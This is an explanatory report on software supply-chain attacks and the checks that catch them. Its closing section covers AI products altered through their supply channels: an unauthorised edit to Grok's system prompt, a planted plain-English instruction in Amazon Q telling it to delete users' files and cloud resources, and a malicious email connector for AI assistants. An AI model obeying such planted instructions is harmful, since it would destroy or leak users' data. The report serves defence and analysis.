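A more recent assessment from Google, *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), draws partly on the company's work for customers. It concludes with high confidence that tampering with a supplier's source code or update mechanism "remains rare". Google had identified only a handful of cases from 2025 and early 2026, and most were espionage against a deliberately small number of targets. One was the Notepad++ attack. In another, altered installers for DAEMON Tools, a Windows utility, collected information about many computers so that the attackers could choose which to pursue.

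Attacks on open-source packages, by contrast, have surged. Vanderlee and Carrera cite figures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, showing that the number of malicious packages identified rose 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. The most common target is npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages, which accounts for 50.2% of the attacks in Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report*, a security vendor's study of recent incidents.

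The attack on axios in March 2026 was of this more common kind. Axios is a package that programs use to exchange data with web servers, and programmers and their build systems download it more than 100 million times a week. Attackers tricked its maintainer into giving them access to the maintainer's account, then published new versions that brought in a second, malicious package, which installed a backdoor. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

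The malicious versions of axios were on npm for less than three hours. If people downloaded axios at an even rate all week, they would download it about 1.8 million times in three hours. The number of victims would be much smaller, because many of those downloads would be of older versions and build systems often download the same package repeatedly. But Google helped affected customers in at least 13 countries, and the malicious update reportedly spread to several of the tens of thousands of packages that depend on axios.

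Google classes the axios compromise as an attack on a software dependency, so it is not one of the cases that "remain rare". But anyone who fetched the newest axios during those hours received a malicious release through the official channel, from an account with the right to publish. That is a hijacked update in the ordinary sense, so hijacked updates are rare only if releases of open-source packages are excluded.

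### Why the counts disagree

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, first edition | Ten years to 2020 | Publicly reported attacks and exploitable flaws | 115 entries; hijacked updates 27% |
| ENISA | January 2020 to early July 2021 | Attacks on both a supplier and its customers | 24 attacks; 12% on processes, including updates |
| Vanderlee and Carrera | 2025 and early 2026 | Tampering with suppliers' code or update mechanisms, with open-source packages counted separately | A handful |
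| Open Source Security Foundation | 2024 to 2025 | Malicious open-source packages identified | Up 1,444% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what is being counted. In February 2020, two accounts uploaded more than 700 malicious packages to the public collection for Ruby, a programming language. A list of incidents might treat this as one entry, while a count of packages would rise by more than 700. A few prolific attackers could therefore have caused a large part of the 1,444% rise, and better scanning some of it. The rise doesn't mean that the average programmer was 15 times as likely to install something malicious.

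All the counts are too low because they omit attacks that nobody has found. The most recent period will usually appear to have had fewer attacks than it did. The Atlantic Council published its first edition in July 2020, five months before FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor. Google's assessment, published on 30 July 2026, does not list AOMEI, although attackers had been tampering with the company's servers since April.

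The known share of hijacked updates is probably also too low, because they are likely to be more common among undetected attacks. Anyone can download and examine a public package, and Vanderlee and Carrera note that people discover malicious packages much faster than other tampering. However, the Atlantic Council may have overstated the share, because it relied on media articles and researchers' write-ups, which tend to favour dramatic attacks by states.

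These counts also can't show one user's risk without estimates of how many update channels exist and how many people use each. Suppose there are 100,000 products and attackers hijack 30 of their channels a year, about ten times the rate in the Atlantic Council's list. Someone with 50 of those products would then have about a 1.5% chance each year that attackers had hijacked at least one of their channels. These inputs are guesses, and attackers prefer widely used products, so the true figure for a typical user could be well above or below this. Attackers who did hijack one of a user's channels might still have no interest in that user, as with nearly everyone who installed the altered CCleaner.

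### Abandoned channels

When a supplier closes or loses interest in its software, its update domain can lapse, but the installed programs continue to contact it. Anyone who then pays to register the domain can respond to their update requests.

Time4Popcorn is an abandoned version of Popcorn Time, a program for watching films and series through file-sharing networks. *CVE-2026-30612* (Teusink, 2026), a notice from the security company Eye Security, describes its updater, which started with the computer and regularly checked for updates over an unprotected connection. On Windows and macOS, the updater installed whatever it received, in the background and with full rights, while on Android it asked the user first.

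In June 2026 Teusink published instructions for switching off the updater and recommended removing the program. Most users of Time4Popcorn, a long-discontinued film program, were unlikely to read them. Eye Security then registered one of the abandoned domains and used it to send an update that disabled the updater. On Windows the update stopped the updater and prevented it from restarting, but deleted no files, according to InternetUA's *Дослідники вимкнули Time4Popcorn через ризик створення ботнету* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge. The company admitted that changing other people's computers raised ethical questions, but said the only alternative was to do nothing.

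*Dead Popcorn Time Updater Put Millions of Computers at Risk of Takeover* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the researchers disabled the updater on 2 million systems. *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (The Hacker News, 2026) counts updates sent, which could be higher because a computer might have requested the update again if it failed. The two numbers may still be close, because a successful update ended the requests.

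The security company Huntress found a similar gap in April 2026, in adware (software that shows unwanted advertisements) signed by Dragon Boss Solutions. The adware's updater had delivered programs that disabled antivirus protection, and nobody had registered its main update domain. Anyone who bought the domain could have run any code on the affected machines, according to SecurityWeek. Huntress bought it first and recorded contact from 23,565 different internet addresses in 24 hours, according to VPN Central's *Dragon Boss Solutions update flaw exposed 23,000+ endpoints*. This count is only a rough guide to the number of machines, because computers in an office can share one address, a laptop can use several in a day, and automated scanners also contact such domains.

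These figures count the machines an attacker could have reached, not actual attacks. Incident counts can miss a lot of risk, since one forgotten film program left about 2 million systems open to takeover. Someone on the same network as a Time4Popcorn user could also have answered the updater's requests without owning the domain, and Eye Security, which bought the domain later, would have no record of it.

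### The danger of leaving flaws unpatched

People who refuse all updates avoid hijacked ones, but they keep every security hole that the supplier has since fixed. Attackers routinely use such holes. Cisco Talos ranked the 100 flaws it saw attackers target most in 2025, and nearly a quarter affect frameworks and libraries that many programs share. React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, ranked first even though it became public only in December.

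Attackers also keep exploiting old flaws. Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging component Log4j, became public in 2021, and safe versions have long been available. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (Grgic, Maksimovic and Laskov, 2026) cites research that found attackers still exploiting it years later. The paper also cites a count of nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025, of which about 39 million (roughly 13%) were vulnerable versions.

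To hijack an update, an attacker usually has to break into a particular supplier or win its trust, but once a flaw is public, any attacker can try to exploit it against anyone who has not installed the fix. This is a strong reason to expect that, for most people, refusing security updates is more dangerous than accepting them.

These figures do not measure how much hijacked updates and unpatched flaws differ in danger. Talos ranks flaws by how often attackers target them, which leaves out how many break-ins result. The Log4j figure counts downloads rather than machines, and the Atlantic Council counts incidents rather than victims. Incident counts also leave out severity. One of the handful of recent cases in Google's assessment led to the theft of about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency, and NotPetya did far more damage than that. NotPetya also belongs on both sides of the comparison because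 it used a hijacked update and unpatched flaws.

Refusing updates is an unreliable defence against hijacked ones because it helps only users who stop updating before the malicious release. For example, firms that stopped updating M.E.Doc after the backdoored release of 15 May 2017 would have missed the later clean release that seems to have limited the XData attack.

How quickly to install an update depends partly on what it fixes. A day's delay would have avoided the malicious axios versions, but a public website with the React2Shell flaw needed its fix quickly. The odds are also different for a government office that foreign spies want to break into than for a household. The case for updating rests on security fixes, and many changes sent to users have another purpose. AOMEI's users received malware through a channel for promotional pop-ups, and they could have blocked that channel without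 missing any security fixes.

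## Which checks would have caught which attack

Most people are safer installing updates than refusing them, so they depend on checks that stop or expose a malicious release. The updater can verify signatures, reviewers can read the source code, and outsiders can rebuild the program to see whether they get the same file. Suppliers can record every release in a public log, users can wait before installing, and administrators can monitor what their machines send out.

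The table shows whether each check would have caught the attack in each of the six main cases if someone had applied it properly at the time. The "yes" and "no" entries follow from what investigators found, and all other entries are conjecture.

| | Signature check by the updater | Source review | Reproducible build | Transparency log | Three-day wait | Monitoring of outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
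| SolarWinds | No | No | Likely yes | No | No | Possibly |
| M.E.Doc | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Likely no |
| CCleaner | No | Likely no | Likely yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Notepad++ | Yes | No | Likely no | Likely yes | Likely no | Possibly |
| AOMEI | Likely yes | No | Likely no | Likely yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| xz | No | Likely no | Likely yes, if built from the repository | No | No | No |

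Signature checks and rebuilding work against different attacks. Together they would probably have caught every attack in the table except perhaps M.E.Doc, about which too little is known. Suppliers who follow a standard checklist may still have gaps. Grgic and colleagues cite a study of ten security frameworks that found at least three useful safeguards missing from all ten.

### Signature checks and source review

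A signature check stops attackers who can replace a file but cannot sign it. The Notepad++ attackers controlled a server at the hosting company but not Ho's signing key, and the updater now rejects installers without a valid signature. AOMEI Backupper did not check who had written its configuration files, so a signature check would probably have blocked the attackers' package too. This is less certain because AOMEI never established how its attackers got in, and they might have been able to reach a signing key.

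A signature check would not have caught the SolarWinds or Piriform attacks, because the suppliers themselves signed the malicious programs. It would also have accepted the xz archives, which Jia Tan signed with an accepted key. Whether a signature check would have caught the M.E.Doc backdoor depends on whether the attackers added the backdoor before or after any signing, which the public reports do not establish. NotPetya arrived as a command to that backdoor, so it did not go through the normal update check.

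Source code review would not have caught the attacks on SolarWinds, where the repository was clean, or on Notepad++ and AOMEI, where the attackers delivered separate programs. The CCleaner attackers had reached the build server, so they did not need to alter the stored source. Part of the xz backdoor was in public source code, but Kekäläinen concluded after an audit that a diligent reviewer would have missed it.

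Reviewers also need to know they are reading the right code. According to Kekäläinen's blog, Optimized by Otto, only 93% of Debian's source packages have their history on Debian's code-hosting site, and nothing guarantees that this history matches what a developer uploaded.

### How reproducible builds work

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. For example, the build tools may write the current time into the program, which changes its hash. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) also lists folder names, file order and random values among the common causes. Developers have to remove these differences before a mismatch can count as evidence of tampering.

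Suppose five organisations rebuild the same release on their own servers. If intruders have tampered with the supplier's build server, the five will get one hash and the supplier's file will have another. To hide the change, the intruders would have to tamper with all six servers in the same way.

Users can require that software be reproducible before they install it. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the method, describes a demonstration for Debian in which a tool checks every package with two independent rebuilders before installing it. The installation succeeds only if the package and everything it depends on are reproducible.

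Rebuilding Orion from SolarWinds' repository on a clean machine should have produced a program without the backdoor. The same probably applies to CCleaner. But outsiders did not have either product's source code, so only the supplier or someone it trusted could have rebuilt them. Intruders who had been inside SolarWinds for a year might also have found the clean machine.

Rebuilding would have given less protection to users of Notepad++ and AOMEI Backupper. The suppliers' genuine files would have passed the rebuild check, while the malicious ones went to a few users or were available for minutes. To catch the malicious files, an updater would have had to compare the file it received with the rebuilders' hash, as the Debian tool does.

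### How much software anyone can rebuild

Linux distributions that build packages on their own servers do best at reproducible builds, because they keep a record of the source and tools they used. Reproducible Builds reports that 36,485 packages in Debian's testing version, or 95.4%, built reproducibly on standard PC processors. Another 3.3% built, but the results differed. For Nix, the package collection behind NixOS, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann found a rate of up to 93% in 2024.

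Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the project would keep new packages out of testing if it could not reproduce them, and would block updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible. The rule took effect on 9 May, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. A follow-up message from Debian (2026) allows exceptions and notes that Debian's two test services measure reproducibility differently. The more relevant one for users is reproduce.debian.net, which tries to rebuild the exact packages they download.

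A build that works today may fail later. F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps, had confirmed 18,904 app versions as reproducible when it published them. When researchers tried again, they could rebuild 15,831, or 83.7%, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026). Of these, 94% were still identical to the published versions, so about 79% of the original 18,904 were still reproducible. Most of the failed builds needed a component that was no longer available, according to a summary of the study by Reproducible Builds (2026).

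The figures are much lower for the public registries where programmers get packages, because each maintainer builds packages in their own way and uploads the result. Solarin and colleagues distinguish reproducible packages from verifiable ones. A package is verifiable only if an outsider can work out which source, tools and instructions the maintainer used. They tested 34,005 packages from four registries and counted a rebuild as a match if it differed only in details that do not affect the code, such as documentation.

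On npm, the registry that distributes axios, 50.9% of attempted rebuilds finished for packages without a signed record of their origin, and 52.9% of those matched the published package. That means about 27% of attempts produced a match. The equivalent figure for Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, is about 65%. Both figures are too high for the registries as a whole, because the sample left out packages with no link to public source code.

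Rebuilds matched the published files more often for packages with a signed record of their origin, but mostly because those packages' maintainers had better habits. When Solarin and colleagues tested the same packages with and without the record, using it raised the match rate by at most 3.6 percentage points. Small differences in tools caused many of the mismatches. For instance, the maintainer of the Python package tidesurf built it with version 3.2.3 of a tool, while the rebuild used version 3.2.6 and produced different files.

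Stricter comparisons give lower rates. Dietrich and colleagues rebuilt 12,180 popular releases from the Python registry, and found that 15.4% of rebuilds were identical byte for byte with one rebuilding tool and 19.1% with another. *AROMA+* (2026) picked 100 Java packages distributed through Maven whose developers had tried to make them reproducible. The researchers fully reproduced five, and 44 would not build. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Under default settings, 2.7% of the images that built were identical.

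Few of these mismatches are likely to be attacks. If four out of five honest packages fail a byte-for-byte comparison, a failure is weak evidence that a package is malicious. These surveys also cover only software with public source code, which excludes the products in four of the six cases.

### Would a rebuild have exposed the xz backdoor?

An ordinary rebuild would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because the malicious script was in the release archive and everyone who built from that archive in the same way would have got the same backdoor. Muto and Suzaki, whose paper the Reproducible Builds project also summarises, make the more general objection that a rebuild can reproduce a compromised build.

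Malka tried a different comparison, building xz once from the maintainers' archive and once from the archive that GitHub generates from the repository. The archives often differ for harmless reasons, but in those cases the programs built from them should still be identical. Malka found that they were identical for a clean version of xz.

With the backdoored version 5.6.1, the finished libraries were identical too, because NixOS did not meet the script's conditions for adding the backdoor. Malka then set the variable the script checked for and built xz again. This time the library from the maintainers' archive was 48 kilobytes larger and contained an extra function known to belong to the backdoor.

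Comparing a build from the xz release tarball with one from the repository would probably have exposed the backdoor on Debian or Fedora, where it was active, but not on NixOS as it stood. Malka already knew which condition to set to activate it there. Somebody would also have had to run the comparison routinely, and it would have failed if Jia Tan had also put the malicious build script in the repository.

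Distributions could also deal with the archives directly. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) suggests refusing to build from archives that differ from the repository, or publishing a recipe for deriving the archive so that others can check it. The PostgreSQL database project already makes its archives reproducible. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes separating the stages of a build so that code hidden in test files cannot get into the finished library.

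Another gap lies between suppliers and distributions. In Debian's *Include git commit id and git tree id in .changes files* (2026), a developer says that about 8% of the source archives in Debian unstable cannot be shown to match the ones the original projects published. Rebuilding a package from doctored source would not reveal the tampering. Debian's debaudit service now looks for such mismatches.

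### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

All of this assumes that the rebuilders' own tools are honest. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why that may be false. Most compilers are written in the language they compile, so developers use the existing version to build the next one. An attacker could exploit this in four steps:

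1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. The login program's source looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick.
2. The attacker makes a second change, which applies when the compiler is compiling a new version of itself. It inserts both changes into the new version.
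3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the resulting compiler as the official one.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

The backdoor no longer appears in any source code, but whenever someone compiles the clean compiler source, the installed compiler puts both changes back. The new compiler does the same to its successor, and every login program they compile gets the backdoor. Comparing rebuilds won't reveal it if all the rebuilders use descendants of the same compiler, because their results will match. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, cannot protect people from untrusted code.

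SUNSPOT had a similar effect, but it was a separate program on one build server, so a rebuild elsewhere would have avoided it. None of the six attacks is known to have used a compiler that reinfects itself. Malka thinks such an attack would be extremely complex, but had to assume that nothing like it had affected the xz comparison.

David A. Wheeler answered Thompson with diverse double-compiling, a method he presented in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation. An investigator first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler that other people made independently. The result will not be identical to the suspect compiler, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should do the same job, since it comes from the same source.

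The investigator then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again, and compares the result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler is free of tampering, the two files should be identical, because two compilers correctly built from the same source produce the same output from the same input. If it contains Thompson's additions, the files will differ because the new one will lack them.

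Several assumptions have to hold:

- The source code must be the code that supposedly produced the suspect, and the investigator must know how it was built.
- The compiler must produce the same output each time, or harmless differences will look like tampering.
- The second compiler must not contain hidden code that affects this test. It may have other faults, and even other backdoors.
- The computer and the program that compares the files must be honest too.

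Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one with a deliberate attack. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but the source could still contain a backdoor visible to anyone who reads it. Reviewers therefore still have to look for backdoors in the source, a check that Thompson's attack had made useless and the method makes useful again.

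Developers have since made it easier to find an independent starting point. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis presents pnut, a C compiler that comes as readable source code and runs in any standard command shell. Because many shells were written independently, an attacker would have to corrupt every one that an investigator might choose. Developers of the Guix distribution build everything else from a 357-byte program, which is short enough for a person to check by hand.

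### How transparency logs work

A transparency log is a public list of releases. The operator can add entries, but nobody can remove them without being noticed. The supplier enters the hash of each release, and the updater installs a file only after checking proof that its hash is on the list.

An updater can check that its file is in the log without downloading the whole list. In a common design, the log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. Changing any entry changes that final value. With eight releases, an updater needs only three other hashes to confirm that its file is included, and with about a million it needs 20. Users and outside monitors also have to compare their final values, because otherwise a dishonest operator could keep one list for the public and another for a victim.

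A public log of update files would have made the Notepad++ and AOMEI attacks much harder, because the updater would have rejected any malicious file the attackers didn't add to the log. In the AOMEI attack, the entry would have remained after the attackers restored the original files. In the Notepad++ attack, anyone could have seen an unexplained second file listed beside the genuine release. In both cases, this assumes that the updater enforced the log check and that the attackers could not replace the updater first.

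The log would not have helped with SolarWinds, CCleaner or xz, because everyone received the same malicious release and the log would have listed it as an ordinary one. Whether it would have helped with M.E.Doc again depends on where the attackers inserted the backdoor, because a file altered on the update server would have had no entry.

Someone therefore has to examine what the log contains. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes monitors that rebuild every changed package and raise an alarm if the result does not match the published hash. The log ensures that the monitors and the user have the same file, and a matching rebuild shows that the file was built from its source code.

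### What a three-day wait would have achieved

Waiting before installing a new release gives other people time to find out if it is malicious. Dependabot, a tool that proposes package updates to programmers, has waited three days by default since July 2026. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend that programmers who use npm packages wait at least 24 hours.

| Attack | Time from release to discovery | Result of waiting three days |
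|---|---|---|
| axios | Under three hours | Malicious versions gone before installation |
| CCleaner | 28 days (15 August to 12 September 2017) | Installed 25 days before discovery |
| xz | 33 days (24 February to 28 March 2024) | Installed 30 days before discovery |
| SolarWinds | 263 days (24 March to 12 December 2020) | Installed 260 days before discovery |

The SolarWinds figure starts from the signing date of one affected update. Avoiding that update by waiting would have meant leaving Orion's security holes open for almost nine months. A long wait did work against the xz backdoor. Users of Debian's stable version effectively waited many months for new releases, and the backdoor never reached them.

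Waiting to install updates can also help by accident. M.E.Doc's last backdoored update came out on 22 June 2017, five days before NotPetya. A firm that waited three days would have installed it before the attack, but one that waited six would still have been running an earlier, clean version. With AOMEI, the result would depend on whether the updater downloaded the files again after the wait. If it did, it would almost certainly get the genuine ones, because the attackers served malicious files for only minutes at a time. The Notepad++ attackers, however, kept their access for months and could have sent their chosen users the same malicious file again.

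If every user waits three days to install a new release, though, nobody may discover a malicious one before it reaches them all at once. Defenders of waiting usually reply that security companies can use automated scanners to test new packages as soon as they appear, and that the delay gives the real maintainer time to notice a release somebody else published.

This reply is good for crude attacks on public packages but weaker for the attacks in the table. Almost all antivirus engines missed the altered CCleaner, and SUNBURST's delayed start would have hidden it from most automated tests. In all three slower cases, the first clue came from people or software on machines in real use. Some users will always install an update before others, as Freund did by running a test version of Debian, but a waiting period works better if they watch closely for problems.

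Attackers can also try to get around the delay. If a supplier can skip the wait by marking an update as urgent, so can anyone who has taken over the supplier's account. An attacker might instead add a malicious file to an old release that has already passed the waiting period. The Python registry has prevented this since July 2026 by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Vanderlee and Carrera also warn that some older package tools silently ignore the waiting-period setting, so programmers may think they have a delay when they don't.

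### Origin, sameness and behaviour

A signature check shows which key holder issued a file, and a reproducible build shows whether the file came from particular source code. Transparency logs help show whether all users received the same file. A waiting period helps only if other people find the problem in the meantime. Only source review, traffic monitoring and tests of the running program examine what the software does, and these are the checks that could still work when an authorised supplier sends the same harmful update to everyone.

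Outgoing traffic is useful evidence because most of these attackers needed their malware to communicate with them. The CCleaner malware sent descriptions of computers to a server unrelated to Piriform, and a text editor such as Notepad++ has little reason to contact unknown addresses. The remote-control tool and backdoor on AOMEI users' machines would also have needed a connection. An administrator might have noticed any of these connections, but few households have anyone monitoring their traffic.

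Blocking outgoing traffic works better than monitoring it. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend firewall rules that let important machines contact only approved addresses. Such rules could have cut SUNBURST off from its operators even though its traffic looked like Orion's. But they would have let the M.E.Doc backdoor's traffic through because it went to the supplier's real update server. Monitoring outgoing traffic would also have missed the xz backdoor, which waited for the attackers to connect to it.

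Automated tests can look for suspicious behaviour before an update goes out. *Not In My Git Yard* presents a system called Lily, which feeds a program many varied inputs for ten minutes and records the kinds of requests it makes to the operating system. Lily raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not make for the same input. Most new features pass because their behaviour is new but not unusual for the program.

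In trials on 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases, Lily detected an average of 83% of the backdoored ones and raised false alarms on 4.3% of the safe ones. If one of 1,000 releases had a backdoor, Lily would have an 83% chance of catching it and would raise about 43 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable, because Lily also narrows the search to fewer than a dozen lines of code. The researchers think Lily would probably have stopped the attacks on PHP, vsFTPd and ProFTPD.

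The xz backdoor would have been harder to trigger, because it ran only commands signed with the attackers' private key, and varied inputs would almost never include one. A ten-minute test would also have ended long before SUNBURST became active. Tests would likewise miss a hidden change to an AI model if it caused misbehavior only on an input the testers never tried.

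## AI products altered through their own supply channels

Suppliers can change an AI agent's weights, instructions, tools and surrounding code while people are using it. In the incidents made public by early December 2026, outsiders and insiders tampered with instructions, tools and code. Nobody has reported a case in which they tampered with weights.

### An edit to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering harmless questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. In a statement posted the following night and quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. The change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which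 xAI said violated its policies and values.

Grok's system prompt is on xAI's servers, so an edit to it can affect every user from the next reply onwards without anyone installing anything. If xAI's account is complete, the model's weights did not change, and a change to its written instructions was enough to make it push a political topic on people who had asked about something else.

People noticed quickly because Grok posted public replies about South African politics under unrelated posts. An instruction that took effect only when somebody asked about that subject would have been much harder to spot.

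xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online. Whoever made the edit had got round xAI's existing review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. The company said it would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

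Publishing the prompts lets outsiders criticise the changes that xAI discloses. It gives users less assurance than a transparency log does, because their software can't confirm that the server is using the published text. Someone who bypasses the review process could also change the prompt without updating the public copy.

xAI did not name the person responsible. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. Grok had questioned the Holocaust's death toll as well, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the May edit was the cause. Outsiders could see what Grok wrote, but they depended on xAI to explain why.

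### A destructive instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that people add to VS Code, a popular code editor. In July 2025 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shipped an official release, version 1.84.0, that contained malicious code added by an outsider. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the malicious code to an access token in the configuration of AWS's build system, which had more permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to add code to the assistant's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in the release.

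The added code was meant to instruct the assistant, in plain English, to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The assistant would have worked out the necessary commands itself and run them with whatever access its user had given it. A scanner that looks for known malware could easily miss such an attack, because the destructive part is a few sentences of ordinary prose.

Press reports at the time said the extension had been installed nearly a million times in total, but AWS did not say how many people had received version 1.84.0. It reported no damage, saying a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running. The intruder gave a different reason in a statement to the news site 404 Media, quoted by SC Media. They said they had planted "a wiper designed to be defective", meaning a data-destroying program that would not work, to see whether Amazon would admit to its poor security.

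Both explanations can be true, since the intruder may have made the mistake on purpose. Either way, AWS's release process let the malicious code through, and customers were safe because the code was faulty.

AWS first acknowledged the incident on 23 July, after 404 Media published its article, according to BeyondMachines. In its first bulletin, AWS said only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change. Two days later, it updated the bulletin to say that the malicious code had been in the release customers received. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to replace it.

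### An email tool that copied every message

Agents often reach mailboxes, databases and other services through connectors built to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools. In September 2025 a developer published a connector called postmark-mcp on npm, the JavaScript registry. It let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a mail delivery company. Koi, the security company that exposed it, found that version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

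The change was in the tool, not in the model or its instructions. When the assistant asked the tool to send a message, the tool also sent it to an extra recipient and reported success. The assistant could not see that recipient, so an agent with entirely good values would have leaked its user's mail in the same way.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The security company Snyk gives the same dates and describes a rapid series of versions in between. Koi presents the case as a betrayal of long-standing trust and warns that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before it turns malicious, but this package had been available for only two days. People who trusted it probably relied less on its history than on its name and the developer's record, which included 31 other packages.

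The package used Postmark's name, but Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own connector on npm. The developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository. This means nobody hijacked Postmark's update channel, but anyone who installed an early version of the package and later updated it received the malicious line from the same publisher.

Koi's estimate of the harm is too rough to rely on. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed 20% led to active use, and counted each of the resulting 300 as an organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But the package had only 1,643 downloads in total, according to The Hacker News, and some downloads of any npm package come from automated scanners. Koi also sells a product for blocking such packages, so it benefits if readers find the case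 alarming.

Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies that were already installed kept forwarding their users' mail.

### LiteLLM and the TeamPCP campaign

LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. Other AI software often includes it, so people can have it installed without having chosen it. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the Python package registry. Both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*).

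The malicious versions searched the computer for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, then sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the source code repository was clean, because the attackers had uploaded their files directly to PyPI.

LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws, without specifying a version. Attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Dholakia and Jaff believe that a malicious copy of Trivy then ran in the environment that held LiteLLM's publishing credentials and stole them.

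Trend Micro explains that the attackers were exposed by a bug that made their malware endlessly start new copies of itself, crashing the machines it was on. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is a running account by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the problem to PyPI. Someone using the owner's account closed a GitHub discussion of the attack, and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts too.

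LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the software, was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. Pipelines are automated systems that build and test programs, and one organisation can run thousands of them. Thieves may also never use most of the credentials they steal, so neither number measures how many organisations suffered a serious loss.

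The criminal group TeamPCP claimed responsibility. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the group made money from stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. Datadog Security Labs links the LiteLLM attack to a series that also hit npm packages, a tool from the security company Checkmarx and, on 27 March, the Python package for the communications company Telnyx. Vanderlee and Carrera say the campaign ran from February to May 2026 and that the group tried to move from compromised AI software into the rest of its victims' networks.

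LiteLLM passes requests to AI models and returns their answers, so malicious code in it could have rewritten either. TeamPCP seems to have wanted only credentials, which it could sell. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that attackers who get into an organisation's AI systems could also use them to find and extract sensitive information.

LiteLLM has since separated its security scans from its publishing system and begun replacing its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. It also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code in its repository, and all of them matched.

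### Later cases in 2026

On 11 May attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages. One was version 2.4.6 of the package that programs use to call models from the French company Mistral AI, according to LiteLLM's notice about the attack. The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the package. LiteLLM's users were safe because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's servers without using the package.

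Attackers altered an extension that connects Cursor's code editor to Anthropic's AI agent, Claude Code, and Cursor's extension marketplace served the malicious copies for about 11 hours on 29 October. Cursor's *Security notice* says that Anthropic did not make these copies and that they affected at most 5,000 users. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's staff as saying that the company's official channels were unaffected.

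The malicious copies collected information about the computer and tried to set up permanent remote access. According to Cursor's updated notice, an error in the code stopped part of this from working except in the very rare case where someone had started Cursor with administrator rights. The notice also adds a second malicious version to the one Cursor first announced.

The attackers had reached the marketplace through AI agents' logs. They began with a stolen access key for Fireworks AI, which Cursor used to train and run models. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the key opened a store of old logs from Cursor's coding agents, mostly from 2025. Some logs still contained credentials, which let the attackers into more of Cursor's systems. There they found a credential that let them put their files on the server that delivered extensions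 (Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Coding agents handle passwords and keys as they work, so a supplier that keeps logs of that work may be unintentionally storing its customers' secrets and its own.

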